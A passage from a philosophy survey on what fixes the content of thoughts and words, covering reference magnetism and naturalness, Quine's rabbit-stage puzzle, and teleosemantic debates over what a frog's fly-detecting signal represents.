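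Sud does not take these results to refute the naturalness constraint. If the ordinary meanings of "something", "not" and "or" are more natural than the twisted ones, the ordinary interpretation is again the most eligible. Lewis may already be entitled to this answer. Williams observes that definitions in terms of the perfectly natural properties also need words such as "and", "not" and "every". The ordinary meanings of these words therefore have the shortest possible definitions, although they are not properties that physics discovers. But the favoured meanings would then include both charge and negation, and it is not obvious what these have in common.

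Neither result undermines Lewis's assignment of content to whole beliefs, because every sentence keeps its truth conditions. The results matter if people think in a mental language with its own symbol for "something", or if an account of thought has to identify the concepts within a belief.

### Rectangular Europe

"Gold" refers to an element, not to a broader category that includes both gold and fool's gold. This seems to support the view that naturalness helps determine reference, since the element is the more natural candidate, but people who learn the chemical facts also judge that fool's gold is not gold. In *Reference Magnets and the Grounds of Intentionality*, Chalmers asks whether naturalness affects reference directly or only through such judgments.

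Chalmers calls the second possibility weak reference magnetism. Speakers take "gold" to stand for a fairly natural kind of stuff, and the word refers to the element because the element fits that description. On strong reference magnetism, which Chalmers attributes to Lewis, naturalness constrains reference whether or not speakers care about it, and it is the only constraint of this sort. Ordinary usage appears to support the weak version. "Mass" has to stand for something natural, "weight" less so, and "Canberra" hardly at all, as we would expect if the importance of naturalness depended on speakers' attitudes.

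The strong version faces a dilemma. If naturalness can overrule the judgments of people who know all the relevant facts and have thought carefully, then "Europe" might refer to a rectangle, because a rectangle is a more natural region than one with thousands of bays and inlets. Geographers would be wrong about most of Europe's borders, and they could not discover the error from maps or satellite images. Chalmers, who credits the example to John Hawthorne, finds this incredible. But if naturalness never overrules such judgments, then speakers' own descriptions, such as "the natural stuff that plays this role", seem to account for all of its effect on reference, and the direct constraint is redundant.

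Lewis's emerald example avoids the first half of the dilemma. Although naturalness outweighs fit, the people in the example never see the blue emeralds. If they did, they would say those emeralds were not green, so the verdict matches their informed judgment.

The second half is harder to answer, but it leaves naturalness only the role of breaking ties between the ordinary interpretation and permuted ones. Speakers' descriptions cannot break these ties, because the permuted interpretations also change what "natural" refers to, so something outside speakers' theory must. Chalmers allows that naturalness could do this without ever overruling an informed judgment. He finds the resulting picture odd, since naturalness would need to fix the reference of only one word, "natural", and descriptions containing that word could fix the reference of the others.

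Chalmers prefers to look for constraints other than naturalness, such as a concept's role in inference. For some of the most basic concepts, he also appeals to our acquaintance with what they stand for, and he suspects that this acquaintance depends on consciousness. He still gives naturalness a limited role where a person's dispositions are missing or irrational, as they may be for adding very large numbers.

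### How weak a constraint can be

In the abstract of *Reference Magnetism Does Not Exist* (2024), Jared Warren rejects even a modest role for naturalness. Warren grants that some properties are objectively more natural than others but argues that their supposed pull on reference is arbitrarily weak, and that the best explanation for this is that there is no pull.

One might defend these claims by looking at ordinary words. If naturalness exerted a pull of any definite strength on meaning, a large enough difference in naturalness should outweigh a small enough difference in use. Yet people can easily mean very unnatural things. Goodman gave "grue" its meaning with a brief definition, and "Europe" follows the coastline even though simpler shapes are available. However weak we suppose the pull to be, we can look for a word whose use outweighs it. If use always outweighs naturalness, we have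 no reason to believe in the pull.

But a constraint that is too weak to outweigh anything else can still break ties. An election rule might favor the older candidate, for example, but only when the votes are equal. If naturalness works like this, the examples of "grue" and "Europe" do not count against it. Lewis would have to give up trading naturalness against fit, but he could keep his answer to exact ties.

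There do seem to be ties, and Williams takes one example from Hartry Field. Isaac Newton's use of "mass" fits both rest mass and a quantity that also includes energy of motion. Physicists did not distinguish the two until the twentieth century. Many people would say that Newton was talking about rest mass, and naturalness might explain why. A causal theorist might explain it equally well, if rest mass alone stands in the right causal relations to Newton's use of the word. Field himself concluded that Newton's word was indeterminate.

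Schwarz asks what would be wrong with accepting indeterminacy whenever the facts about use do not settle what a word means. Perhaps nothing would be wrong with accepting it in Newton's case. But Lewis's swapped worlds produce a tie between the interpretation on which Mary wants soup and the one on which she wants soup that becomes a kangaroo. Accepting indeterminacy here would mean denying that Mary's desires have fairly definite content, and both sides of the dispute over consciousness agree that they do.

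### Why break ties in favour of the natural?

Many rules would break the tie between interpretations. Williams (2010), in *Reference magnetism and the reduction of reference*, imagines two theorists, Sensible Sandy and Crazy Cate. Sandy uses Lewis's measure, which counts the length of definitions starting from the perfectly natural properties. Cate counts length in the same way but starts from the permuted counterparts of those properties. Her rule therefore favours permuted referents for our words, and it breaks ties as well as Sandy's does. It is hard to see why metaphysically fundamental properties should be specially connected to what people mean, since the ancient Romans could talk about soup without knowing about electric charge.

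Sandy can reply that a theory must be judged by its results, and that only Lewis's rule makes "rabbit" refer to rabbits. Williams takes this reply seriously but, drawing on Field, suggests that the choice between the two rules may be conventional, even if one convention is objectively best. That would be a serious concession, because theorists who settle the matter by convention are in the position of Quine's linguists, whose preference for "rabbit" did not make that translation correct.

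In the other two papers, Williams offers Lewis a better answer, which begins with laws of nature. Lewis held that the laws are the generalisations in the best theory of everything that happens, where the best theory combines simplicity with information. But simplicity depends on vocabulary. Someone could define "*F*" to mean "is such that physics is true" and replace the whole of physics with the single sentence "Something is *F*". To prevent this, Lewis required that the basic terms of a theory stand for perfectly natural properties.

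Williams proposes that the correct account of what people mean is the best theory of how they use their language. Such a theory has to be simple, by the same standard we apply to any other theory. Naturalness is then not a special rule for reference, and Cate has to explain why the study of meaning should have its own standard of simplicity. The proposal also helps to explain how linguists can discover meanings. They look for the simplest theory that fits the evidence, and a meaning is correct because the best such theory assigns it.

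This answer also faces the problem of Pythagorean worlds, because it uses the same measure of simplicity. It also assumes that no further fact makes one interpretation correct. Lewis let simplicity help determine what the laws are because he did not believe in separate law-making facts. If there were such facts, the true theory would be whichever matched them, however complicated it was. A defender of phenomenal determinacy believes there is a comparable fact about the walker's thought, which is what it is like to think it, and so has no reason to let simplicity determine what the walker is thinking about.

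## Rabbits, rabbit stages and undetached rabbit parts

Causal theories easily exclude interpretations on which RABBIT, the walker's mental symbol for rabbits, refers to cherries or numbers, because neither makes her think RABBIT when the grass moves. Quine's candidates are harder to exclude because, as Williams points out in *Gavagai again*, they occupy just the places where we expect to find rabbits. When a rabbit reflects light into the walker's eyes, a stage of the rabbit and the rabbit's ears do too.

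Some philosophers deny that a rabbit has stages in the way that it has ears. But if there is such a thing as one second of a rabbit's history, whatever we call it, we still need to explain why RABBIT does not represent that.

### Why causes, probabilities and functions do not decide

In every possible situation, a rabbit is nearby if and only if a rabbit stage is, and the same is true of undetached rabbit parts. Theories that fix content by comparing situations therefore cannot determine which of the three a thought is about.

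Take Dretske's definition of information, which uses probabilities. Let *R* be the claim that there is a rabbit nearby and *S* the claim that there is a rabbit stage nearby. Neither can be true without the other, so for any signal *r* and background knowledge *k*,

P(*R* | *r* and *k*) = P(*R* and *S* | *r* and *k*) = P(*S* | *r* and *k*)

If a signal makes it certain that there is a rabbit, it also makes it certain that there is a rabbit stage. The same problem arises under the weaker definition of information in Collier's *Seeing Past Causes* (2018), which requires only that a signal change the probability of what it carries information about. If a rustle in the grass raises the probability of a rabbit from 0.1 to 0.8, it does the same for a rabbit stage. Dretske also cannot appeal to learning, as he did to separate water from oxygen, because no teacher could show a child a rabbit stage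 without a rabbit.

Fodor's theory of asymmetric dependence needs one of these counterfactuals to be true and the other false:

- If rabbits did not cause RABBIT, rabbit stages would not cause it.
- If rabbit stages did not cause RABBIT, rabbits would not cause it.

Both seem to be true, because rabbits and their stages affect the walker in the same way. If either failed to cause RABBIT, the other would too. Since the dependence is mutual, RABBIT means neither *rabbit* nor *rabbit stage* on a strict reading of Fodor's conditions. The theory works better when one property can occur without the other. Collier describes cells in a toad's brain that respond to worm-shaped moving objects. Even if all such objects in the toad's surroundings were brown, the cells would not represent brown, since they would still fire at a worm-shaped object of another colour.

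Theories that appeal to natural selection face the same problem, because selection depends on causes. Suppose that foxes pounce when they are in a certain brain state, and that the state spread because pouncing caught rabbits. Every successful pounce also caught a rabbit stage and many undetached rabbit parts. Gates (1996), in *The price of information*, applied Quine's problem to causal and informational theories, and observed that a mechanism selected for detecting horses has also been selected for "its uncanny ability to detect undetached horse parts". Papineau's theory relies instead on the condition under which the behaviour succeeds, but that condition is the same however we describe the prey.

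This may not matter much for a fox. If its brain state signals only that there is a rabbit nearby, the signal is true on the same occasions under all three interpretations. But the walker can also think that the rabbit is white, that its ear is torn, or that it was here yesterday. An interpretation of RABBIT has to work in all these thoughts.

### White rabbits and rabbit ears

Quine claimed that adjustments to other words could always make up for a change in what "rabbit" refers to. Richard (1997) illustrates this with an interpretation of German on which "Katz" refers to undetached cat parts, "Hund" refers to undetached dog parts, and the rest of the language is adjusted so that every sentence keeps its truth value. Gareth Evans tried to find such adjustments in "Identity and Predication" (1975) and argued that the obvious ones fail.

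Suppose that "rabbit" is true of undetached rabbit parts, and consider a brown rabbit with one white foot. It is not a white rabbit, so "white" must not be true of any of its parts. Williams sets out the options that Evans considered:

- "White" might be true of all white things. Then it is true of the foot, which is also a rabbit part, so the foot counts as a "white rabbit".
- "White" might be true of the parts of white rabbits. This excludes the foot but gives the wrong result for white houses.
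- "White" might be true of the parts of any white thing. This works for houses, but the foot is itself a white thing, so its parts count as "white rabbits" again.

Evans did not claim to have ruled out every possible adjustment, and Williams found one that works better. Whether "white" is true of a part can depend on how we group it with other parts. When the topic is rabbits, we group all the parts of one rabbit together, and "white" is true of a part only if the whole group has a white outer surface, so it is not true of a bit of the white foot. When the topic is feet, we group that bit only with the rest of the foot, so "white" is true of it.

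Fodor's objection in *The Elm and the Expert* (1994) is harder to answer. It uses two words of the same kind, "rabbit" and "ear". Let "A" name the left ear of a rabbit, and suppose again that "rabbit" and "ear" are true of undetached parts.

1. A is an undetached part of a rabbit, so "A is a rabbit" is true.
2. A is also an undetached part of an ear, if we count the whole ear as a part of itself, so "A is an ear" is true.
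3. If "and" has its ordinary meaning, "A is a rabbit and A is an ear" is true.
4. It follows that "Something is both a rabbit and an ear" is true.

Nobody who understands these words would accept the last sentence. So if an interpretation must respect the inferences people are willing to make, this one is wrong.

Williams considers treating "rabbit" and "ear" in the same way as "white". We would count A as a rabbit only when we group it with the rest of the rabbit, and as an ear only when we group it with the rest of the ear. The third sentence would then be true only if the grouping changed halfway through. But the words "rabbit" and "ear" themselves seem to prompt that change, and it is hard to find a principled reason to forbid it. Without such a reason, a person who tugs a rabbit's ear and says "this is a white ear, but it is also a mostly black rabbit" is stating a fact, even though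 it sounds like a pun to an ordinary speaker.

An interpreter can also change the meaning of "and", much as Sud changed the meaning of "something". Suppose when "and" joins two descriptions of a part, the result is true only if the part belongs to a single whole that fits both descriptions. No whole is both a rabbit and an ear, so the third sentence is now false, as it should be. The same change gives the right result for the brown rabbit, because its white foot is not a whole rabbit.

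Fodor can object that this is no longer "and". People infer "P and Q" whenever they accept both P and Q, and on the new interpretation this inference can lead from truths to a falsehood, as it would in the third step above. But the people in question never accept both that A is a rabbit and that A is an ear, so the difference never shows in what they infer. A theorist can insist that the correct interpretation must make basic rules of inference valid in every case. This requirement, a kind of charity, rules out the new "and" without appeal to consciousness, but it does not follow from any fact about what causes RABBIT.

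Gates argued that each attempt to repair informational theories takes them further from their aim of explaining content in naturalistic terms. This complaint is too strong if it covers dispositions to infer, since scientists can investigate how one brain state leads to another. It is more convincing against the requirement that these inferences be valid, because validity concerns truth, which depends on what the symbols mean.

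Ray (1997), in *Fodor and the Inscrutability Problem*, used three counterexamples to argue that dispositions to infer cannot distinguish contents finely enough. Wakefield (2003), in *Fodor on Inscrutability*, thinks Fodor's proposal withstands the objections of Gates and Ray if we apply it to the mental language, but fails because Fodor assumed without good reason that all the predicates involved apply to the same sort of thing. An interpreter might, for example, let "rabbit" apply to undetached parts that last for years, and "ear" only to momentary stages of ears. Nothing is both a lasting part and a momentary stage, so this interpretation passes Fodor's test. One could reject it because it would need complicated adjustments elsewhere, beginning with the sentence "Rabbits have ears", but that would rely on simplicity rather than on the inference from "and".

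### Stages of one rabbit

Fodor thought his test also excluded rabbit stages, since a stage of a rabbit normally includes a stage of its ear. But an ear stage is only part of a rabbit stage, just as an ear is only part of a rabbit, so "Something is both a rabbit and an ear" is still false if the words refer to stages.

Evans objected that the stage interpretation cannot handle the past tense. If a rabbit died while running, no later stage could make "A rabbit was running" true now. Williams, following earlier replies to Evans, answers that the sentence is true as long as there was a running rabbit stage at some past time. "This rabbit was running" is about an animal that is still here, and it is true if the present stage belongs to the same rabbit as an earlier running stage.

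Counting is a more obvious problem. If one rabbit spends Tuesday in a hutch, the hutch contains countless rabbit stages that day. But an interpreter can adjust "same" as Quine suggested, so that stages of one rabbit count as the same, and the count is then one.

Some activities, such as reading *War and Peace*, take longer than a stage lasts, so it is unclear how "John read *War and Peace* yesterday" could be true of a momentary stage of John. Williams allows a verb to apply to a stage relative to a stretch of time, such as the whole of yesterday. This makes the interpretation more complicated but keeps the sentence true.

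Williams covers only a fragment of English and does not think one can prove that every sentence keeps its truth value. The interpretations may disagree in unusual cases, such as an animal that splits in two. But the stage interpretation agrees with ordinary usage on nearly all the sentences critics have used against it. The structure of thought therefore counts strongly against the undetached-parts interpretation but hardly at all against the stage interpretation.

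### What does the causing?

The theories of the last few decades may treat causes too crudely. An event can cause something in virtue of one of its properties and not another. A brown millipede, for example, makes a toad's cells fire because of its shape, not its colour. Collier explains that Neander's theory relies on this distinction and holds that a state represents the property it has the function of responding to.

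Neander applies the idea even to properties that necessarily occur together. Being worm-shaped and being either worm-shaped or a four-sided triangle are two such properties, because four-sided triangles are impossible. Neander holds that the second, disjunctive property causes nothing. If so, natural selection could not have favoured a response to it, and Pitt was wrong to assume that selection cannot distinguish between properties that necessarily occur together. Collier leaves open whether the disjunctive property causes anything, but notes that if Neander is right, every version of the theory can use this answer.

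The answer does not carry over easily to rabbits. Mentioning four-sided triangles adds nothing that could affect a toad, whereas a rabbit stage has a shape and a colour and reflects light. The light that reaches the walker at noon left the rabbit an instant earlier, and nothing the rabbit does that afternoon can affect it. The noon stage therefore seems a better candidate for the cause of the walker's thought than the whole animal, and the side of the animal facing her seems better still. A defender of the ordinary interpretation might reply that being a rabbit explains why the animal has this shape and coat, since it grew from a rabbit embryo. But someone who prefers stages can give the same explanation in terms of a long series of them.

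White doubts that we could ever be justified in saying that a system responds to one property rather than another when the two necessarily coincide, and notes that Neander mentions the problem in a footnote without answering it. If the properties differ in what they cause, functions will differ accordingly. So far nobody has identified a causal difference that favours rabbits over rabbit stages or undetached rabbit parts.

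A related suggestion is that causal theorists and Quine both wrongly assume that perception distinguishes between objects but not between the aspects they present. If so, a solution would need perceptual input that is sensitive to aspects from the start. The toad shows how this could work for shape and colour, where an experimenter can vary the colour of a dummy worm and keep its shape. But nobody can present the aspect of being a rabbit without the aspect of being a rabbit stage. White also observes that the problem arises for simple shapes. If we say that perception presents a circle as round, we can still ask whether it represents a circle, a circle stage or a set of joined arcs.

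### Are rabbits more natural than their stages?

Naturalness could favour rabbits over rabbit stages and undetached rabbit parts even if all three always occur together and neither causes nor probabilities distinguish them. This requires us to assign content to the concept RABBIT and not only to the whole thought.

Naturalness helps most in ruling out undetached parts. The left half of a rabbit has no boundary down the middle, because the flesh continues across it. It is like the cat-shaped chunk of matter that Lewis compared with his cat. A single atom is highly natural, but the property of being an atom in a rabbit is less natural than being a rabbit, because its definition has to mention rabbits. The interpretation as a whole is also more complicated. Williams needs one relation to connect the stages of a rabbit over time and another to connect its parts in space.

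The comparison with stages depends on how things persist. Philosophers hold at least three views of this:

- On the endurance view, the whole rabbit is present at every moment of its life and has no temporal parts. A stage is then at most a piece of the rabbit's history, and we would naturally define it by mentioning the rabbit.
- On the perdurance view, a rabbit extends through time as a road extends through space, and consists of its stages. We could define rabbits as suitable series of momentary things, and rabbit stages as members of such series. The second definition is longer, but only slightly.
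- On the stage view, which Theodore Sider and Katherine Hawley defend, the rabbit in front of the walker is a stage. It was there a minute ago in the sense that it is suitably connected to an earlier one.

If the endurance view is correct, naturalness has a good chance of excluding stages. Lewis could not use this argument because he believed in perdurance, and on that view rabbits have a small advantage, though it might still break an exact tie. Those who think that biology has its own perfectly natural properties could add that animals grow and breed but their momentary stages do not. A believer in stages will answer that a stage can also be growing if it is suitably connected to smaller stages before it and larger ones after it.

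On the stage view, rabbits are stages, so a theory on which the walker is thinking about a stage gives her thought its ordinary content, and the candidate to exclude is the long series. We therefore need to know what rabbits are before we can use a theory of naturalness to decide which of these candidates is right.

### Keeping track of one animal

The walker keeps track of rabbits over time. When a rabbit runs behind a bush and comes out on the other side, her visual system may treat it as the same animal and add what she sees to what she already knows about it. If a second rabbit appears, she starts a new mental record. She also follows the animal's outer edge and does not make a separate record for every ear and foot. According to Williams, Evans thought that simplicity requires words to apply to objects whose boundaries in space and time speakers are sensitive to.

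This behaviour counts against a crude interpretation on which each record stands for a single momentary stage, because such a record would be out of date almost at once and there would be no point in adding to it. It also counts against interpreting the record as standing for an ear, since the walker keeps the same record when the ears are hidden. But more careful interpretations already allow for this, because they can say that each record collects information about connected stages and that the walker treats two stages as "the same" when they belong to one rabbit. Successful tracking requires the animal that comes out from behind the bush to be the one that went in, which can be true whether the animal endures or is a series of stages.

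White uses this kind of tracking in the case for consciousness. Attention helps bind separately processed features into the perception of one object, and how a person attends to a rabbit may determine whether she sees a lasting animal or a collection of stages or parts. White believes attention does this by changing what the experience is like. The obvious objection is that the brain could do the binding without any experience, and that this processing alone would fix the content.

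White replies that we would have little reason to think that attention affects content if we did not notice its effect on experience. But this concerns how we know what we perceive, and something other than experience could still determine what we perceive. White adds that unconscious processing has determinate content only through the conscious perceptions it normally helps to produce. On this view, when a person with blindsight correctly guesses that an unseen line is horizontal, we say that the brain represented a line and not a line stage only because the same processing would represent a line in someone who saw it. But White's argument for this relies on the failure of causal and functional theories, so it cannot also be a reason to expect them to fail.

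Binding does not clearly favour either side. A system that joins a rabbit's features into one lasting record may represent a lasting rabbit or a connected series of rabbit stages. Even if the record is conscious, that does not by itself explain which of the two it represents.

There are nevertheless fewer candidates than Quine supposed. Undetached parts fit badly with the way people combine RABBIT with EAR, unless we also change the meaning of "and", and they do poorly on naturalness and simplicity. Single stages do not fit the way people count and follow animals. That leaves enduring rabbits, rabbits extended in time, and stages connected to other stages. These are different kinds of object, so the choice between them is not a matter of vague boundaries. But which animals are rabbits, how many there are, and where each of them went are the same on all three interpretations, which differ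 mainly on what sort of thing an animal is.

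## What the frog's signal is about

Rabbits and rabbit stages always occur together, so no experiment could show which of them a brain responds to. A simpler problem is the frog, which snaps at passing flies but also at pellets of about the same size. Some state of its brain connects the sight with the snap, and philosophers disagree about whether this state represents a fly, something edible, or only something small, dark and moving. The case matters because defenders of causal and functional theories start with simple signals like this one and hope to extend their explanations to human thoughts.

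### What makes frogs and toads snap

A frog surrounded by food that does not move will starve, but it will leap at almost anything that is the size of an insect or worm and moves like one. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) recorded the activity of single fibres in the optic nerves of leopard frogs to find out what the eye sends to the brain. They placed a grey metal hemisphere, 14 inches across, in front of the frog's eye and used a magnet behind it to slide small objects over the inner surface. They measured an object's size by the angle it takes up at the eye, in degrees. A little finger at arm's length takes up about one degree.

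Some fibres responded to sharp edges, some to moving edges and some to dimming. The researchers found the remaining fibres the most remarkable and called them net convexity detectors. Each of these fired when a small object, up to 3° wide, moved through its part of the frog's view, and it kept firing if the object stopped there. It did not respond to changes in general lighting or to the straight edges of large dark objects. In one test, the researchers moved a dark square 8° wide through an area of about 7°. The fibre did not fire if a side of the square entered first but responded well if a corner did.

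They also showed the frog a colour photograph of grass and flowers, taken from a frog's point of view. Waving the photograph seven inches from the eye produced no response, but moving a fly-sized object, 1° wide, across it produced an excellent one. When they fixed the object to the photograph and moved the two together, the response disappeared. These fibres therefore respond to a small dark object when it moves against its background.

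Ewert's *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads* summarises decades of similar work on the common toad. Experimenters moved black shapes around a toad against a white background and counted how often it turned towards the shapes. A stripe attracted the toad when it moved lengthwise, like a worm, but not when it moved sideways, in what the experimenters called the "anti-worm" position. Toads show this preference as soon as they have changed from tadpoles, before they have caught any prey.

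Certain cells in the toad's midbrain also respond more strongly to worm-like stripes. In toads that were free to move, one of these cells fired rapidly in response to a worm-like stripe shortly before the toad turned towards it. A sideways stripe of the same size produced only one or two impulses, and the toad froze. When Ewert destroyed a nearby region that normally inhibits these cells, both the cells and the toad stopped distinguishing the two stripes. Electrically stimulating the layer that contains these cells makes a toad make the movements it uses to catch prey.

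Toads snap at the front end of a black stripe on a white background, but at the back end of a white stripe on a black one, so they usually miss the white stripe. According to Ewert, the toad aims where the light dims, which is at the front of a dark stripe and the back of a pale one. The dimming guides the snap, but the snap is useful only if it hits the prey.

These experiments show what triggers the signal and what the signal makes the animal do, but not which of these facts, if either, fixes its content. Ewert regards the toad's cells as prey detectors because their firing reflects how likely something is to belong to the category toads treat as prey. Neander thinks the same cells represent a small, elongated object moving along its longest axis.

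### A fly, food, or something small and dark

Everyone in the dispute accepts that the frog's signal is about the thing flying past, but they disagree about which of that thing's properties the signal represents. Philosophers call this the vertical problem. The different answers also imply different views about when the signal is wrong. When the frog snaps at a pellet, the signal is false if it means that a fly or some food is nearby, but true if it means that something small, dark and moving is nearby.

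Fodor argued that natural selection cannot settle what the frog's signal is about. Suppose that where the frog's ancestors lived, all flies were small, dark, moving things, and all small, dark, moving things were flies. Snapping at one was then exactly as useful to them as snapping at the other. We can describe the function of the frog's detector either way, and if the signal's content depends on which description we choose, nature has not fixed that content.

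Martínez's *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy* shows with a calculation that the problem remains even when the match is imperfect. A detector's contribution to fitness is the combined value of its hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections, weighted by how often each occurs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a frog snaps at 100 small dark things. It gains 10 units from each of the 80 that are flies and loses 1 unit on each of the other 20.

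| Description of the detector | Hits | False alarms | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects flies | 80, worth 10 each | 20, costing 1 each | 780 |
| Detects small, dark, moving things | 100, worth 7.8 on average | 0 | 780 |

The second description reclassifies 20 false alarms as hits, but the frog has eaten the same flies and gained the same benefit. Selection depends on the benefit, so it gives us no reason to prefer either description.

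One popular reply separates the properties that selection favoured from those that came along with them. Elliott Sober illustrated the difference with a toy that sorts balls by size as they fall through holes. If all the small balls are red, only red balls reach the bottom, but they get there because they are small. Artiga (2011), in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*, explains how defenders of teleosemantics apply this to frogs. If small dark things had been pellets instead of flies, frogs would not have evolved to snap at them. If flies had looked like red triangles, frogs would have evolved to snap at red triangles. So frogs seem to have been selected for catching flies.

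The same reasoning also supports other answers. Frogs would not have evolved to catch flies if flies had not been food, so Millikan concludes that the signal represents food. Two critics, Goode and Griffiths, extend the reasoning by pointing out that catching food helped frogs only because it increased their fitness. The signal should then mean that something fitness-enhancing is nearby, and so should every other signal in nature. Artiga thinks that Goode and Griffiths misuse Sober's distinction too, but their example shows that these counterfactuals do not single out the answer we want unless we add some further principle.

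### What the signal is for and what sets it off

Millikan's principle is to look at the systems that use the signal. The frog's tongue and stomach did their job in the past when the thing in front of the frog was food, whether or not it was black or a fly. But the job also required the food to be safe to eat, and Millikan excludes safety from the signal's content only on the grounds that the frog's eye receives no information about it.

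Martínez doubts that this works, and uses Neander's example of a male hoverfly that chases passing females. Mating produces offspring only if the female is fertile, but the male cannot see whether she is, so on Millikan's view his signal should mean only that there is a female. Suppose that one in ten of the small things that fly past is a female and that nine in ten females are fertile. The probability that any given thing is a fertile female is then 0.09. If eight in ten of the things that set off the signal are females, the signal raises this probability to 0.72. It therefore carries information about fertile females, at least in the ordinary sense of changing the odds. Martínez argues that it also does so on Millikan's own account of information. Millikan suggested in reply that "fertile female" might be an acceptable content if nothing more specific followed, but the same calculation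 works for fertile females that will live long enough to lay eggs.

Papineau tries to stop the content from becoming too specific by considering only what the tongue-snapping system does without help from other systems. Its own task is to catch flying insects, so the signal represents flying insects. Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, objects that the task might equally be to catch non-poisonous flying insects, since no other part of the frog has the job of checking for poison.

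Carolyn Price gives an answer similar to Millikan's, something like "nutritious fly". She thinks the contents we attribute to an animal should make its behaviour reasonable. Pietroski's imaginary kimu, for instance, have a better reason to climb a hill if they want to avoid predators than if they want to see something red. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that wanting to see red might be reason enough. It also raises the question of whether contents that make behaviour reasonable are the ones brain scientists need. Theories of vision usually hold that the brain first represents an object's surface features, then uses them to work out hidden properties, such as whether the object is edible.

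Neander, who accepts that picture of vision, looks instead at what triggers the signal. A frog's visual system responds to things because they are small, dark and moving, not because they are nutritious, so the signal represents something small, dark and moving. On this view, a frog that snaps at a pellet represents it correctly. Neander finds it odd to say that a healthy frog is mistaken when its visual system is doing what it evolved to do. Frogs can still misrepresent, for example when damage to the thalamus makes them try to catch an experimenter's hand or their own limbs.

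Neander argues that the frog makes no mistake about the pellet because the frog is healthy. The toad that snaps behind a white stripe casts some doubt on this reasoning, since the toad is healthy too but seems to get the stripe's position wrong. Neander could treat this as an illusion, as she accepts that a healthy visual system can misrepresent a colour in unusual surroundings. But then the frog's health is not enough to show that it makes no mistake about the pellet.

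Fodor's charge therefore does not refute teleosemantics, since Millikan and Neander can each say whether the signal is about a fly or a small dark thing. They emphasise different parts of the same evolutionary story, in which frogs benefited because small dark things set off the signal and because many of those things were food. Defenders of either theory have to explain why the part they emphasise matters more.

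### Why the properties go together

Martínez proposes that the frog's signal represents flies as a kind, rather than any one property from the list. The frog's detector could evolve only because being small and dark regularly went with being nutritious. Something must have kept these properties together, in this case the reproduction of flies, which produces more small, dark, nutritious things. Some philosophers of science define a natural kind as a cluster of properties that a mechanism keeps together in this way. On Martínez's theory, the signal represents the kind whose mechanism made the signal's evolution possible.

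But many mechanisms operate at once. If the whole Earth were a self-regulating system, it would keep flies together with many other things, including the planet's iron core. Martínez therefore chooses the mechanism that adds the fewest properties to those that mattered in the detector's evolution.

In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga objects that Martínez's theory does not exclude patterns of light on the retina from the cluster, since they also regularly accompanied the frog's food. He also objects that animals seem to represent some things, such as redness, that are not clusters of properties. Artiga's own theory begins with Millikan's list of conditions that helped the users of the signal do their job. This list excludes the retinal patterns. His theory then selects the property on the list that best explains why the others occur together.

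Artiga's main example is the dragonfly, which catches its prey in 95 per cent of attempts and has neurons that respond to small moving targets, about 1–2° wide. If dragonflies ate only mosquitoes, the list would include being a mosquito, being small, having wings and being nutritious. Being a mosquito explains the other three properties, while being small doesn't explain any of the rest, so the neurons would represent mosquitoes. Similarly, honeybees collect water to cool their hives. Being H₂O explains why it is liquid and why it cools things as it evaporates, so their signal represents water.

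Real dragonflies also eat aphids, leafhoppers and many other insects. Being a mosquito does not explain why something else is an aphid, so no single property on the list explains all the rest. Artiga accepts that the content is then something like "a mosquito or an aphid or a leafhopper", and thinks "bug" is a good enough approximation. Frogs have a varied diet too, so their signal would have the same kind of content.

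Artiga's theory has an advantage over Millikan's and Neander's, because it uses a relation among the candidates themselves and so does not have to favour either the causes of the signal or its uses. Like Lewis's appeal to naturalness, it relies on objective differences between properties to settle what the subject's own behaviour and history leave open. The two also face a similar question. For Artiga, the question is why a signal should be about whatever explains the other candidates. Artiga answers that causal and functional theories already make content depend on explanation, and that the results match what scientists and ordinary people say. The second reason is weaker because people disagree about what the frog's signal means.

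### The fly, the light and the retina

Even if the signal represents a fly and not just a small dark thing, we have to explain why it is about anything outside the frog. The fly reflects light into the frog's eye, the light forms a pattern on the retina, and the pattern sets off the signal. The frog's visual system evolved to respond to both flies and these patterns. The distality problem is whether the signal is about the fly or the pattern. Garson, in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, separates it from the vertical problem, which arises once we agree that the signal is about the fly.

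Theories like Millikan's can quickly rule out light and retinal patterns as what the signal is about, because these do not feed a frog. Theories based on how the signal arises need a longer argument. In 1986, Dretske discussed the problem using marine bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets pull them down towards magnetic north, and so into mud that contains little oxygen, where they thrive. A person with a bar magnet can lead them up to their deaths. We could say that the magnets have then misrepresented where the low-oxygen mud is, or that they have correctly indicated the direction of the local magnetic field. Dretske concluded that we have no principled way to choose when a creature has only one way of detecting something.

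A kangaroo rat may detect a rattlesnake by sight or by sound, and either can produce the same inner state. The state is about the snake, which the two have in common, rather than the retinal pattern or the sound, since each can produce the state without the other. Someone could still say that the state represents "this retinal pattern or that sound". Dretske answered that an animal that can learn will keep adding to the list of stimuli that produce the state. If the rat learns to recognise rattlesnakes by smell, the smell will produce it too, so no fixed list describes what the state has represented all along.

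Learning solves the problem only for animals that learn. Toads prefer worm-like shapes before they have any experience of prey, and people have innate visual abilities too. Neander's solution does not require learning. She holds that a perceptual state *R* represents *C*, and not something nearer to the brain, if the following conditions hold:

1. selection favoured the system for producing *R* in response to *C*;
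2. if selection also favoured it for producing *R* in response to the nearer thing, this was because responding to the nearer thing was a means of responding to *C*, and not the other way round.

The frog's eye responds to retinal patterns as a means of responding to small, dark, moving objects, but not the other way round. This asymmetry is plausible. Peter Schulte argued, however, that it can pick out causes too distant from the signal. Suppose some bugs turn red when they eat potassium, and toads that need potassium have evolved to snap at the red ones. The toads respond to the red colour as a means of responding to the potassium, so on Neander's account their visual signal should represent potassium. But Neander wants visual signals to represent visible features, not hidden ones like potassium.

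In a paper of 2018, Schulte proposed that a perceptual state represents something outside the body only if a constancy mechanism produces it. A constancy mechanism keeps track of a stable feature of an object while the stimulation of the senses changes. A sheet of paper looks white in bright sunlight and in a dim room, for example, and a tennis ball seems to stay the same size as it comes towards us. The angle that an object takes up at the eye is

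angle = 2 × arctan(width ÷ (2 × distance))

which gives these results for three squares in front of a toad:

| Width of the square | Distance from the eye | Angle at the eye |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 100 mm | 5.7° |
| 10 mm | 200 mm | 2.9° |
| 20 mm | 200 mm | 5.7° |

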